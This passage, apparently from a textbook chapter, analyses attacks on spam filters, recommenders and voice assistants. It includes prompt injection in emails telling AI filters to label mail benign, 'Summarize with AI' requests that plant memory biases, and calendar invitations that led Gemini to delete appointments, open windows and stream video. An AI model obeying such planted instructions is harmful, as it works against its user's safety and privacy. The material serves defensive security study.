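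The other defence resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training, assuming that a dictionary attack raises all scores together and leaves their order intact. With this defence, legitimate mail never went to the spam folder. But when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the training messages, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves. The defence would therefore have stopped an attacker who wanted legitimate mail sent to the spam folder, but helped one who wanted to get spam past the filter.

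### One filter, three attackers

Dalvi and colleagues' initial naive Bayes filter caught 80.5 per cent of spam and blocked 0.08 per cent of legitimate mail. Those rates were measured on mail that nobody had adapted to the filter, and how useful they are depends on who is attacking.

If nothing else stops the mail, a filter that catches 80.5 per cent of spam cuts the revenue of a bulk spammer who doesn't adapt to about a fifth. Spammers who were earning less than five times their costs would then lose money. A spammer who finds words that get past the filter can recover all of the lost revenue until the operator retrains it.

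A targeted phisher may want one accountant to pay one false invoice. If the phisher sends ten differently worded messages, and each independently has a 19.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.805¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The real chance may be higher, because the filter's catch rate comes from bulk advertising and the phisher can take an afternoon to make a message look like the accountant's normal mail. Retraining the filter helps little, since there may be no similar attack to learn from.

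The catch rate is irrelevant to the saboteur, who wants the filter to discard a rival's bid. At the current false-alarm rate, the chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 1,200, and the saboteur wants to raise that chance. Sending poisoned mail achieves nothing if the operator never retrains the filter. If the operator retrains it on whatever arrives, the results for SpamBayes suggest that the saboteur has a good chance of success, but somebody would have to repeat the experiment on this filter to measure it.

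| Attacker | What counts as success | If the filter is never retrained | If it is retrained on incoming mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spammer | Sales that cover the costs | Insecure once the spammer finds good words | Fairly secure if retraining is fast enough |
| Targeted phisher | One message that one person believes | Insecure | Insecure |
| Saboteur | One legitimate message that nobody reads | Secure against poisoning | Insecure if the saboteur can guess enough of the message |

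Retraining is the best defence against the bulk spammer, but it also gives the saboteur a way to corrupt the filter. An operator who wants protection against both has to control what the filter learns from, much as the operator of a recommendation engine has to watch for fake ratings.

### Hidden text in real mail

Newer filters use language models, which can judge what the sender wants as well as which words the message contains. Spammers still use the good-word attack against them. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, reports that the security company Barracuda found over a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text. Readers never see this text, so it doesn't put them off as visible padding can.

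Finding a million such emails doesn't show how many reached anyone. One researcher described phishing emails that contained passages about sportswear and a love story in a font too small to see. He told IT Brew that he had come across a few dozen cases that week, but added, "We did not see it work".

The best-documented campaign instead put invisible characters in its emails. Microsoft (2026) had written a search for these characters because attackers can use them to hide instructions that a language model will read and a person won't. An early version kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. The corrected search matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. At the campaign's height, daily volume reached 2.37 million on weekdays and dropped almost to nothing at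 weekends.

The messages that Microsoft examined advertised business loans and contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that a filter would not recognise the words. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had mentioned spammers who broke up words with punctuation. The new version is invisible to the reader but easy to detect, because hardly any ordinary mail contains these characters.

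Microsoft states that its product flagged over 99 per cent of the messages by means that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on links and on the sender's reputation. This is a company's account of its own product, and other filters may have done worse. The remaining 1 per cent could amount to nearly 24,000 messages on the busiest day, though the search for invisible characters may have caught some of those. The senders had also tried to get round the reputation checks by sending their mail through a legitimate marketing service. An analysis of the text classifier alone would therefore have missed both the checks that flagged most of the messages and the senders' attempt to get round them.

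Some attackers address the filter directly. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, an email sent on 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. This is prompt injection, and it makes sense only against a filter that can follow instructions, since a naive Bayes filter would just count the words. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools made up almost all the prompt injection they were seeing in real email. Their employer sells email security, and their observation doesn't show how often these attempts succeed.

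Attackers can also use hidden instructions to cause delay. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes emails whose hidden text could send an AI tool into long chains of reasoning, which might slow down the security staff who rely on it to sort suspicious mail. That could be enough for an attacker who needs only an hour before anyone reacts, even if the tool eventually classifies the email correctly. Hidden instructions that make an assistant act on someone's mailbox are a separate threat, which Sublime Security describes as mostly proof of concept so far.

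### Laboratory attacks and machine-written phishing

Experiments have shown that attacks on language-model filters can work, but reports from real mail mostly have not. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested hidden instructions against language models that detect phishing websites. The attack worked in controlled experiments, against existing detection systems and on real phishing sites. It exploits the difference between what a visitor sees on the page and what the model reads in the page's code. Email allows the same difference, but these results concern web pages, and a mail filter that also checks the sender might still block the message.

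One defence is to give the filter only the text that the recipient will see. Microsoft's product can take a picture of an email and extract the visible text from it, which leaves out hidden passages. This would stop both hidden padding and hidden instructions, but not an attacker whose visible text is persuasive enough.

Language models can also help write that visible text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automated methods in which language models rewrite a text so that another model misclassifies it. The experiments tested these methods against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, on four sensitive classification tasks. One of the paper's motivating examples is a spammer trying to get past a filter. A method like this could do the rewriting as well as the search for good words, which took Lowd and Meek's spammer thousands of test messages.

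Evidence from real mail is more limited. The OECD entry says that attackers use language models to scale up campaigns with hidden text, but a count of emails with hidden text doesn't show how many a model wrote, or whether people fell for the model-written ones more often.

Under the profit formula, language models could make personalised phishing profitable against many more people. Suppose a phisher researches each victim and writes a personal message, and one message in 1,000 brings in $500. Each message is then worth 50 cents on average. If it takes $5 of somebody's time to write, the phisher loses money and has to save the method for rich targets. If a language model can do the same work for one cent, the phisher can write to everyone. The filter would then face bulk messages with few words in common, and retraining works best when spammers repeat themselves.

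## Recommendation engines

A recommendation engine picks a few films, products or videos from thousands and puts them in order. There is often no correct order to compare the result with, so an analyst who calls a recommendation an error has to say whose interest it harmed. A hotel's owner and its guests, for example, may disagree about where the hotel belongs in a list without either being mistaken. A spam filter, by contrast, puts each message in one of two places, and the recipient can usually say afterwards whether it was the right one.

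### How users train a recommender

Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what one person will like from what other people have done. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes the underlying data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell might hold a rating, a purchase or the number of times someone played a song. Most cells are empty because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the items. The recommender predicts what would go in the empty cells.

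A *user-based* recommender finds people whose history resembles yours and suggests what they liked. An *item-based* recommender measures how closely items are related, for instance by whether the same people rate, buy or view both, and suggests items related to the ones you have chosen. Lists headed "Customers who bought this item also bought" are item-based.

People therefore supply training data by using the service. In the poisoning attacks on a mail filter, the attacker wrote the emails but the victim labelled them. Someone with an account on a ratings site supplies the label too, and the operator can't tell from a single rating that it is false, since some people sincerely like films that most others dislike.

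An analyst can compare the list users see with what they would have seen without an attacker's fake accounts. The difference measures the attacker's influence but doesn't show that anyone was worse off. If fake ratings lift a good new novel above a dull one, readers may benefit, while the dull novel's author loses sales because of the fraud. This would be a successful attack under a threat model that protects authors, but might not be under one that protects only readers.

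### Buying a better rating

Suppose a kettle has 20 ratings that average 3.0 stars. Its maker opens ten accounts and gives it five stars from each:

(20 × 3.0 + 10 × 5) / 30 ≈ 3.67

In a shop that sorts kettles by average rating, this could move the kettle from the middle of the list to near the top. If the kettle already had 2,000 ratings, the same ten accounts would raise its average only to 3.01.

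A user-based recommender doesn't take a plain average. It predicts user u's rating of item i from the users most similar to u:

p = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵥ(rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ wᵥ

Here r̄ᵤ is the average of all u's ratings, v runs over the similar users, rᵥᵢ is v's rating of the item, and wᵥ is how similar v is to u. Suppose the recommender uses 20 equally similar neighbours, and everyone's average is 3.6. If all 20 gave the kettle three stars, the prediction is 3.0. If ten of them are displaced by the maker's ten accounts, which each give it five stars, the prediction becomes 3.6 + (10 × −0.6 + 10 × 1.4)/20, or 4.0. To be chosen as neighbours, the accounts have to look similar to real customers, so they must also rate other products.

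Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested such attacks on nearly a million ratings that 7,463 people had given to 3,404 films. O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that fake users could raise or lower a user-based recommender's predictions. They had also found that the fakes had little effect if they rated only a few items, because practical recommenders discount a similarity that rests on few ratings in common. Lam and Riedl therefore had each fake user rate every film. "Random" fakes gave the films they weren't attacking ratings scattered around 3.6, the average for the whole site. "Average" fakes scattered them around each film's own average, which many sites publish. Both kinds gave the highest possible rating to 22 films that the attacker wanted to promote. With 100 fake users, predictions for those films rose by the following number of stars:

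| Fake users | User-based recommender | Item-based recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Average | 1.30 | 0.47 |

A higher predicted rating helps a seller only if it moves the item near the top of the list. On the film site, half of all searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 results, so Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each user's top 40. The attack with average fakes raised the mean from 0.57 films to about eleven for the user-based recommender. For the item-based recommender, the mean started at 0.24 and stayed below one.

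The same 100 average fakes could also demote the films by giving them the lowest rating. The films lost about three-quarters of their top-40 places in the user-based recommender and 71 per cent in the item-based one. So the item-based recommender resisted promotion far better but was nearly as easy to use against a rival. An attempt to demote the films with 100 random fakes instead made the item-based recommender suggest them more than three times as often. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this.

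None of these attacks raised the recommender's average error by more than 0.023 of a star. An operator watching only that figure could easily miss them, because the average covers thousands of films that nobody attacked. Looking for accounts that had rated 3,404 films would have exposed these fakes, but an attacker who cared about detection would rate fewer. Films with few ratings gained the most places in the user-based recommender. Lam and Riedl suggest getting early ratings for new items from critics or trusted volunteers.

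Researchers later designed attacks with more carefully chosen fake ratings. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) developed one for recommenders that represent users and items as a network. When 1 per cent of users were fake, the attack could in certain scenarios get an item recommended to 580 times more real users. A multiple that large is easiest to reach when hardly anyone saw the item before, so it doesn't show that the item reached most users.

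### Videos that people seem to watch together

Fake ratings achieve nothing if the recommender ignores ratings. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists that rely on *co-visits*, where someone views two items in the same session. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the numbers of views of items i and j, and wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits, a published version of YouTube's method scored their similarity as

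s = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢ × wⱼ)

The division stops very popular videos from appearing next to everything, but it makes obscure videos easy to promote. Suppose the last video in a list has 10,000 views, 100 of them in sessions that included the video the list belongs to. An attacker wants to replace it with a video that has 500 views and no co-visits. After m fake co-visits, the attacker's video scores higher if m/(500 + m) is more than 100/10,000, so six are enough. The method excluded videos below some minimum number of views, so the attacker would have to reach that minimum first.

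The real services used other information too, and needed far more fake visits. Over three weeks, Yang and colleagues ran a program on one computer that opened pairs of pages in turn, using a service that cost about $10 a month to hide its location. On YouTube, it made roughly 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. On average, each of the 20 promoted videos ended up in the lists beside more than 200 other videos. Those other videos had over 600,000 views in total, which indicates how many people might see the promoted video but not how many did. The attack also worked on a smaller scale on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On Yelp, for example, a promoted restaurant appeared beside just over 20 others.

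Demoting an item took more work than promoting one. An attacker can't remove a rival item's co-visits, so the program had to promote several other items until they pushed the rival off the end of the list.

These results are old. Google had already described a newer deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it.

### The same ten accounts against other targets

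The kettle's maker could also face a shop that ranks products by purchases. Suppose the kettle sells 40 a month and the bestseller 400. If the ten accounts buy one kettle each, sales rise to 50 and the ranking barely changes. Overtaking the bestseller would take 361 extra purchases, which would cost $10,830 at $30 each.

Yang and colleagues excluded purchase-based lists because the attacker would have to buy the items. The cost depends on the buyer. The kettle's maker would get the price back, less the shop's commission. A 15 per cent commission would come to about $1,600, plus postage, which a place at the top of the list might earn back. Anyone who doesn't receive the revenue, such as a fan of the kettle, would have to pay the full amount. With purchases, a rival also has no equivalent of the one-star rating, because a purchase can't count against an item.

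An attacker may instead want to find out what one particular customer has bought. Ten accounts that have each given a kettle five stars would not help with this, but Calandrino and colleagues describe how an attacker could use ten accounts against a user-based recommender with ten neighbours. The attacker has to know about eight things the customer has bought or rated, and gives every account exactly that history. Each account's nearest neighbours will then almost certainly be the other nine accounts and the customer. Those nine accounts contain only the eight known items, so anything else the recommender suggests must come from the customer's history.

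This attack can leave every public rating and ranking in the shop unchanged, so an operator who tests security by measuring how far fake accounts can shift a product's rating or ranking would find nothing wrong.

### Learning what someone bought

Calandrino and colleagues focused on an attacker who needs no accounts and only watches public lists of related items. If someone who owns five obscure books buys a sixth, the sixth may rise slightly in the lists attached to all five. An attacker who knows about the five can try to identify the sixth by checking those lists every day for a title that rises in most of them at once. Obscure items reveal the most, because a single purchase hardly affects a bestseller's list.

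An attacker can make fewer guesses to get a higher share of them right. Calandrino and colleagues followed three very active users of LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, for four months, assuming that the attacker knew 200 of each person's books. One setting of their method produced 58 guesses per user, half of them right, and another produced six, 90 per cent of them right. In a simulation with 10,000 people from a Netflix dataset, the method identified 4.5 per cent of what sufficiently active users had watched in a month, with 90 per cent accuracy.

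On Amazon they could check a guess only if the customer later reviewed the item. One reviewer, whom they call Mr Smith, had written about many gay-themed books and films. During the experiment, another such film appeared in the lists beside five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank rose from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. They inferred that he had bought it, and within a month he reviewed it. He evidently didn't mind people knowing, but the same inference would work on someone who did. Three cases like this show that the attack is possible on Amazon, but not how often it would be right.

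Defences against the seller can help or hinder the snoop. Lam and Riedl favour item-based recommenders because these are harder to manipulate, but they produce the public lists that the snoop reads. Publishing less about each item hinders both attackers. Calandrino and colleagues used sales ranks to improve their guesses, and Yang and colleagues used view counts to decide where to direct their fake visits. In a simulation, replacing exact view counts with ranges of 2,000 reduced the effect of fake co-visits by about 40 per cent.

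### Reach and sabotage

Unlike a seller, a political campaign that wants voters to see its video benefits from each viewing and doesn't need a purchase, so shop commissions and delivery charges don't limit the attack. The campaign also has to reach voters before the election. Removing fake views a week afterwards doesn't change how anybody voted, whereas a shop that removes fake ratings after a week gives the honest products their places back.

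An attacker may want to reach only certain people. Yang and colleagues tried this on YouTube with 25 accounts they had set up as victims. Using only the videos each account had publicly liked or subscribed to, they made fake co-visits to link those videos to one they wanted to promote. The more fake co-visits they made, the more accounts had the promoted video among their top ten recommendations.

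If 5,000 party members agree to watch a video on the same evening, the recommender receives the same data as it would from 5,000 fake accounts, but the viewers are real people who hold the views they seem to hold. Anyone writing a threat model for elections therefore has to specify whether the aim is to prevent false identities, secret payment or coordination itself. Detecting fake accounts would help only with false identities.

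A saboteur who wants the service to look useless, such as a competitor, needs errors that users notice. Lam and Riedl note that a classical music lover might become suspicious if a recommender suggested a heavy metal album. A record label promoting the album would therefore rather not have it recommended to that listener, while a saboteur would want it at the top of the list. The average error barely changed in the attacks on 22 films, but it would be better at detecting a saboteur who has to spoil recommendations across the whole site. As of 2004, nobody had tested this kind of attack, and Lam and Riedl expected it to look quite different from the others.

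### Text that persuades a language model

People now also ask language models what to buy. In one common design, a search program finds about ten product listings or web pages, and the model reads and ranks them. A seller no longer needs many accounts to influence the ranking, because the model reads what the seller wrote.

In the threat model of *SCI-Defense* (2026), the attacker can rewrite one listing but can't change the other listings, the shopper's question or the model. The goal is to get that listing into the top few places. The attacker prefers fluent text because shoppers also read the listing, which is a payload constraint like the spammer's. One group of attacks adds an apparent step-by-step comparison that ends by choosing the listed product, and another adds first-person testimonials.

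Text can raise a product's rank without looking like an attack. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) uses the internals of open models to find short, natural-sounding additions that move a product up the ranking, and reports stronger and steadier effects than earlier methods. Additions designed for one model also worked on others, so a seller might develop them on a public model before trying them on a shop's private one.

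Such additions can be hard to tell from advertising. *GEO-Bench* (2026) has a language model write up to 60 words of product copy, check where the product then ranks, and try again. The benchmark forbids instructions addressed to the AI. A second model judges whether the text is meant to influence a ranking system or to describe the product to a person. But a sentence about a ten-year guarantee can do both. It gives the shopper useful information if the guarantee exists, and if it doesn't, the seller has committed a fraud that would also have worked on a human reader. The clearest case of an attack on the model is text that changes the ranking but would give no sensible shopper a reason to buy.

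Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) had one program write and revise web text until a second program judged that the text had moved a chosen entity to first place. This succeeded in 62 of 124 trials on two of Anthropic's Claude models. The successful texts worked about 80 per cent of the time on average in new sessions. The trials covered only eight combinations of question and model, and the researchers kept the set of web pages fixed. A real seller would first have to get the page into the search results, so the chance of success against the whole system could be much lower.

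Companies are also already trying to influence assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which Microsoft (2026) described in a report of 10 February. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such requests from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and free software for making the buttons was available.

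This attack poisons one person's assistant at a time, whereas altered text on a product page can affect everyone who asks about the product. Training an assistant to obey only its user does not stop this attack, because the request arrives in the box where the user types. A company that wants customers needs only a biased answer, though attacks that use a poisoned memory to trigger actions raise further problems.

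Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how many people bought anything as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that people had reported in its own product. Its report describes a finance director who signs a contract because of a poisoned recommendation, but this example is hypothetical. There is therefore good evidence that companies want to do this, but much less evidence that it works.

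### When the operator's goal is the problem

Suppose a video service ranks videos by how many minutes it expects people to watch. Someone asks how to bleed a radiator. One video explains it in three minutes, and another takes 25, of which people watch 12 on average. The service puts the longer one first, and the user loses nine minutes on average. Nobody has used fake accounts to manipulate the ranking, and the recommender is doing what its operator built it to do.

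This is arguably a security threat. The user wants to protect their time, while the operator wants something else, knows everything about the recommender and can change it at will. Researchers have treated operators as attackers before. Lam and Riedl mention a proposal to hide users' ratings from a recommender's own administrators, partly in case a retailer took money to rank a company's products highly. The harm to a shopper who buys a bad kettle is the same whether the maker faked the ratings or paid the retailer.

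The counterargument is that operators have the right to choose their recommenders' objectives, so pursuing those objectives does not violate the system's integrity. If every conflict of interest were an attack, a supermarket that puts sweets by the till would be an attacker. Security measures would also not help, because the user would still get the longer video even if the service detected every fake account and kept out every intruder.

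The operator's promises seem the best basis for distinguishing an integrity violation from a harmful design. If a shop tells customers that its list reflects their ratings but secretly sells the top place, it breaks the rule they rely on. For those customers, it is reasonable to call this an integrity violation with the shop as the attacker. If the shop labels the place as sponsored, they can discount it. The video service made no promise about saving people time, so its ranking is better described as a harmful design, and the remedies are competition, consumer law or a different objective. Under this test, an operator could avoid committing a violation by promising nothing, so the law may have to set minimum obligations.

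Threat modelling methods are useful on either side of that line, as they were for the lender's advert-testing software, where nobody had bad intentions either. If a regulator banned ranking by minutes watched, the service might instead rank by how often people come back, with much the same result.

It is also hard to prove that the objective harms anyone, because the operator can answer that people chose to watch the longer video. Ratings are not independent evidence either. Lam and Riedl describe an experiment in which people shown manipulated predictions moved their own ratings towards them. An investigator would need evidence that the recommender had not influenced. For instance, they could give some people a list in random order and ask them the next day whether they had found what they wanted.

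## Voice assistants

A voice assistant carries out spoken commands, usually through a phone or a home speaker. Its microphone picks up speech from the owner, a guest, the television or a caller on speakerphone, whereas a ratings site records which account sent each rating. A threat model for a voice assistant therefore has to specify whose commands the assistant should follow.

### From sound to action

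In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) divide a voice assistant into three parts. In the first, a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and circuits amplify the signal, remove frequencies too high for people to hear and digitise the rest. The second part waits for a *wake word* such as "Alexa", transcribes the speech that follows, often on the company's servers, and matches the text to a command. The third carries out the command by starting an app or controlling another device. The value of an attack depends mostly on what this third part is permitted to do, so an assistant that can unlock the front door, order goods and start a car is a better target than one that can only play music.

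In 2017, Amazon's Echo speaker responded to its wake word in anyone's voice. Apple's Siri required "Hey Siri" in its owner's voice, but then accepted commands in any voice. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual threat model as based on proximity. People near the device count as legitimate users, and walls, locked doors and closed windows are supposed to keep attackers away. Light switches rely on the same assumption, but voice assistants can also respond to speech from a television.

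In April 2017, Burger King broadcast an American television advert in which an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, and viewers' Google Home speakers began reading out an answer. The advert needed no machine-learning attack, because the speakers recognised the question correctly and even perfect speech recognition would not have prevented the response. The advertiser also had no reason to hide the command, because it wanted publicity.

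### Who is in the room

An attacker who wants a speaker to unlock a door might prefer to disguise the command, for instance as part of a voicemail. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the disguise is useful only if someone who would object is within earshot and the device does not answer aloud. If the speaker replies "unlocking the front door", the people in the room will hear that even if they took the command for noise. If nobody is home, the attacker can use any sound that works, including shouting the command through the letterbox.

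The attacker can sometimes bring about the second condition. Sugawara and colleagues expected an attacker to first command the device to set its volume to zero. Some of the devices they tested allowed this, and others could be made barely audible. The device's lights would still show that it had accepted a command, but only to someone looking at it.

It is also unclear what a bystander would find suspicious. Researchers have hidden commands in short bursts of noise and in recordings that sound almost unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues leave open how much less suspicious the recordings would be, because that depends on the surroundings. A second of static might pass unnoticed in a café but not in a quiet bedroom.

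### Commands that sound like noise

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) first considers a black-box attack on a speech recogniser. The attacker takes a spoken command and strips out features of the sound that people use but the recogniser probably does not. The attacker keeps the result if the recogniser still recognises the command and a person doesn't understand it. Otherwise, the attacker adjusts the settings and tries again.

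The researchers played three such commands to an iPhone and an Android phone, with background noise, from about three metres away. They also paid people online to transcribe the recordings.

| Command | Phones, plain version | Phones, disguised version | People, plain version | People, disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
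| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The disguise failed completely for "call 911", which people understood better than the phones did. The researchers had thought that version was unintelligible, but this is hard to judge for anyone who already knows what the recording says. An attacker could avoid the mistake by playing it to strangers first.

A second, white-box attack on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx produced sounds that Sphinx recognised in 82 of 100 attempts, while only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning. But the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, and one command took 32 hours to compute for that loudspeaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) identify this dependence on one model and on particular equipment as the main practical limit of earlier hidden commands, and set out to remove it in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks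 against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*.

These attacks suit someone who wants a device to act while its owner is in the room. They need a loudspeaker nearby, and the phones stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away. The attacker doesn't have to own the loudspeaker and could instead put the sound in an online video and wait for people to play it. A command such as switching on airplane mode, which cuts the phone off from its networks, would then work on strangers' phones.

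Carlini and colleagues also trained a detector that caught 99.8 per cent of commands made by the first method and rejected 0.2 per cent of genuine speech. It caught 69 per cent of commands made by the second method, which were not in its training data. Neither set of commands came from an adaptive attacker.

### Commands that make no sound

Ultrasound removes the need for a disguise because people can't hear it at all. Let m(t) be a recording of the command and f an ultrasonic frequency, such as 25 kHz. In *DolphinAttack*, the attacker plays

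s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

which has no audible frequencies if f is high enough. An ideal microphone would pass on a copy of s, and the next circuit would filter it out. Real microphones also add a small distortion that depends on the square of the signal:

output = A s + B s²

Squaring the cosine gives ½ + ½ cos(4πft), so the distortion includes the term

(B/2)(1 + m)² = (B/2)(1 + 2m + m²)

The middle part of this is B × m(t), the original command at its ordinary pitch. The filter removes the ultrasound and leaves the command, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. The vulnerability is in the microphone, so making the speech model more accurate would not help.

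Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. The maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, and was 165 centimetres for an Echo. Noise reduced the success rate. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise but only 30 per cent of the time in simulated street noise. A portable version, built from a phone and parts costing less than $3, reached 27 centimetres, which might be enough to attack someone while walking past them on a train. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports ranges of over three metres for an Android phone and over two for an Echo. Sugawara and colleagues report that a later system with 61 loudspeakers reached 7.6 metres.

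Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, and defenders can use this difference to detect inaudible commands. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector based on this method that caught 99 per cent of such commands.

Sugawara and colleagues found that the microphones in these devices also respond to laser light as if it were sound, partly because light creates a current in the microphone's chip. The attacker varies the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. All 17 devices tested accepted commands from a 60-milliwatt laser. Some also responded to 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, and two speakers did so when the laser was aimed down a 110-metre corridor. In a more realistic test, the researchers controlled a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill from a bell tower 75 metres away,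 at night and through closed double glazing.

A laser attacker does not need to enter the building but does need a clear view of the microphone, so a closed curtain should stop the attack. The attacker can watch the device's lights through a telescope to see whether a command has worked, and repeat it if not. Phones were harder to attack, with a maximum range of 5 to 10 metres even at 60 milliwatts.

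### The right speaker and the wrong listener

In *skill squatting*, the owner gives a genuine command but the wrong program receives it. Alexa can run *skills*, which are apps that other companies write and users open by name. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues studied Alexa's mistakes on 11,460 speech samples and found that it consistently mishears some words in the same way. An attacker can publish a skill under the name Alexa mistakenly hears. For example, if Alexa regularly heard "Fern Bank" as "Firm Bank", a fraudster could register a skill called Firm Bank and receive commands meant for Fern Bank. Kumar and colleagues also showed that attackers could target groups of people whose speech Alexa mishears in a particular way.

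This attack needs no physical access and works at any distance, but it suits only some goals. The false skill can ask for a password or an account number, which the user may supply. It can't unlock a door unless the user has given it permission. The user may also have no way to notice the switch to the false skill. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out that the Echo's coloured light shows the device's state but not which skill is talking.

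Assistants make the attack easier by turning on a skill as soon as the user asks for it, with no separate installation. In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) tested a defence using data from 116 users. The defence secured about 91 per cent of the skills a user would need, but its false acceptance rate was about 20 per cent, so it could still accept some malicious skills.

### Three goals, one speaker

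A smart speaker in a living room might be able to order goods, open the front door and make calls. An attacker might want to do any of these, and the usual checks do not protect equally well against all three.

| Attacker's goal | Speaker recognition | Spoken confirmation | PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order goods | Helps if the device refuses unknown voices | Helps if someone is home | Helps if the device limits wrong guesses |
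| Open the door of an empty house | Helps only if the lock requires it | No help | Helps if the device limits wrong guesses |
| Listen to a conversation | Helps against strangers' commands but not false skills | Helps unless the attacker can mute it | Weak, because the owner says it aloud |

In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Home and Alexa speakers did not let unfamiliar voices make purchases, presumably because the speakers could not identify whom to charge. The same speakers would unlock doors for anyone, because their makers had designed speaker recognition to personalise content for members of a household. An owner who notices an unauthorised order can also cancel it before it arrives.

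Speaker recognition is weak even on phones, which use it to control access. The phones and tablets in the same study checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word, so an attacker with a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri" could add any command in another voice. The attacker might not need a recording, because on each of four devices trained on one woman's voice, at least one of 18 off-the-shelf synthetic voices passed as hers.

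A burglar would rather nobody was home, so the bystander condition doesn't apply and a spoken confirmation has no one to warn. If the device only wants to hear "yes", the burglar can say that too. A PIN is better, but its strength depends on the lock. Sugawara and colleagues tested a popular smart lock that set no limit on wrong guesses when people used it through Google's assistant. Each guess took 13 seconds, so all 10,000 four-digit codes took

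10,000 × 13 seconds ≈ 36 hours

Alexa allowed three wrong PIN guesses before requiring the phone app, so a burglar guessing at random had a 0.03 per cent chance of success. But a burglar may be willing to enter through any door, and some garage doors opened without a PIN.

The burglar's position also matters. If an ultrasound attack only works within two metres of an Echo, the burglar usually has to be inside the house already, so the attack is of little use for getting in unless they left a transmitter there on an earlier visit. A laser is much more useful to a burglar because it can work from across the street.

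Eavesdropping is different because it requires people to be in the room talking. *DolphinAttack* includes a silent command that makes an iPhone start a video call to the attacker. Someone is nearly always there to hear a spoken command, so hiding it is worth the trouble. For the same reason, an announcement such as "calling a new number" would be a good defence, provided a voice command can't turn its volume down. Requiring a PIN for calls would stop some attackers, but the owner would have to say it in front of whoever was listening, and a false skill could ask for it.

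An attack on a car can be easier when the attacker's goal is narrower. Sugawara and colleagues could unlock a Ford and start its engine through Google's assistant, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted the car out of "park". Ford's safeguard prevented an attacker from driving the car away, but not from stealing a laptop from the back seat.

### When a language model runs the assistant

An assistant built on a language model may read its user's emails and calendar as well as listen for commands, which makes it open to prompt injection. An attacker could put instructions in an email or a calendar invitation, without needing a loudspeaker, a laser or a view of the house.

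Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions to the assistant. When the victim later asks what is in the calendar, the assistant reads the title. The instructions can tell it to wait until the victim types something ordinary, such as "thanks", before it acts. Across the 14 scenarios they demonstrated, which also used emails and shared documents, the assistant deleted appointments, opened windows, switched on a boiler and streamed video of the user through Zoom.

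Speaker recognition does not help against this attack because the owner asked the question. The bystander condition also changes, because the user is present when the attack begins but may not see the instructions. People often ask an assistant about their calendar to avoid reading it themselves.

The extra distance leaves the attacker with less control. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the invitation attack into stages, notes that the instructions take effect only if the assistant retrieves that calendar entry, and that the attacker cannot send new ones afterwards. A burglar could get a window opened this way but couldn't choose when, and the user might be standing next to it. This matters less to an attacker who wants video of the user, because the user is likely to be near the device when the call starts.

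Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. They scored each threat's likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the user has to do. Suppose that an attack needs only a laptop, a beginner's skills, less than a day's work and the victim's email address, can happen at any time, and starts with an everyday question. It scores

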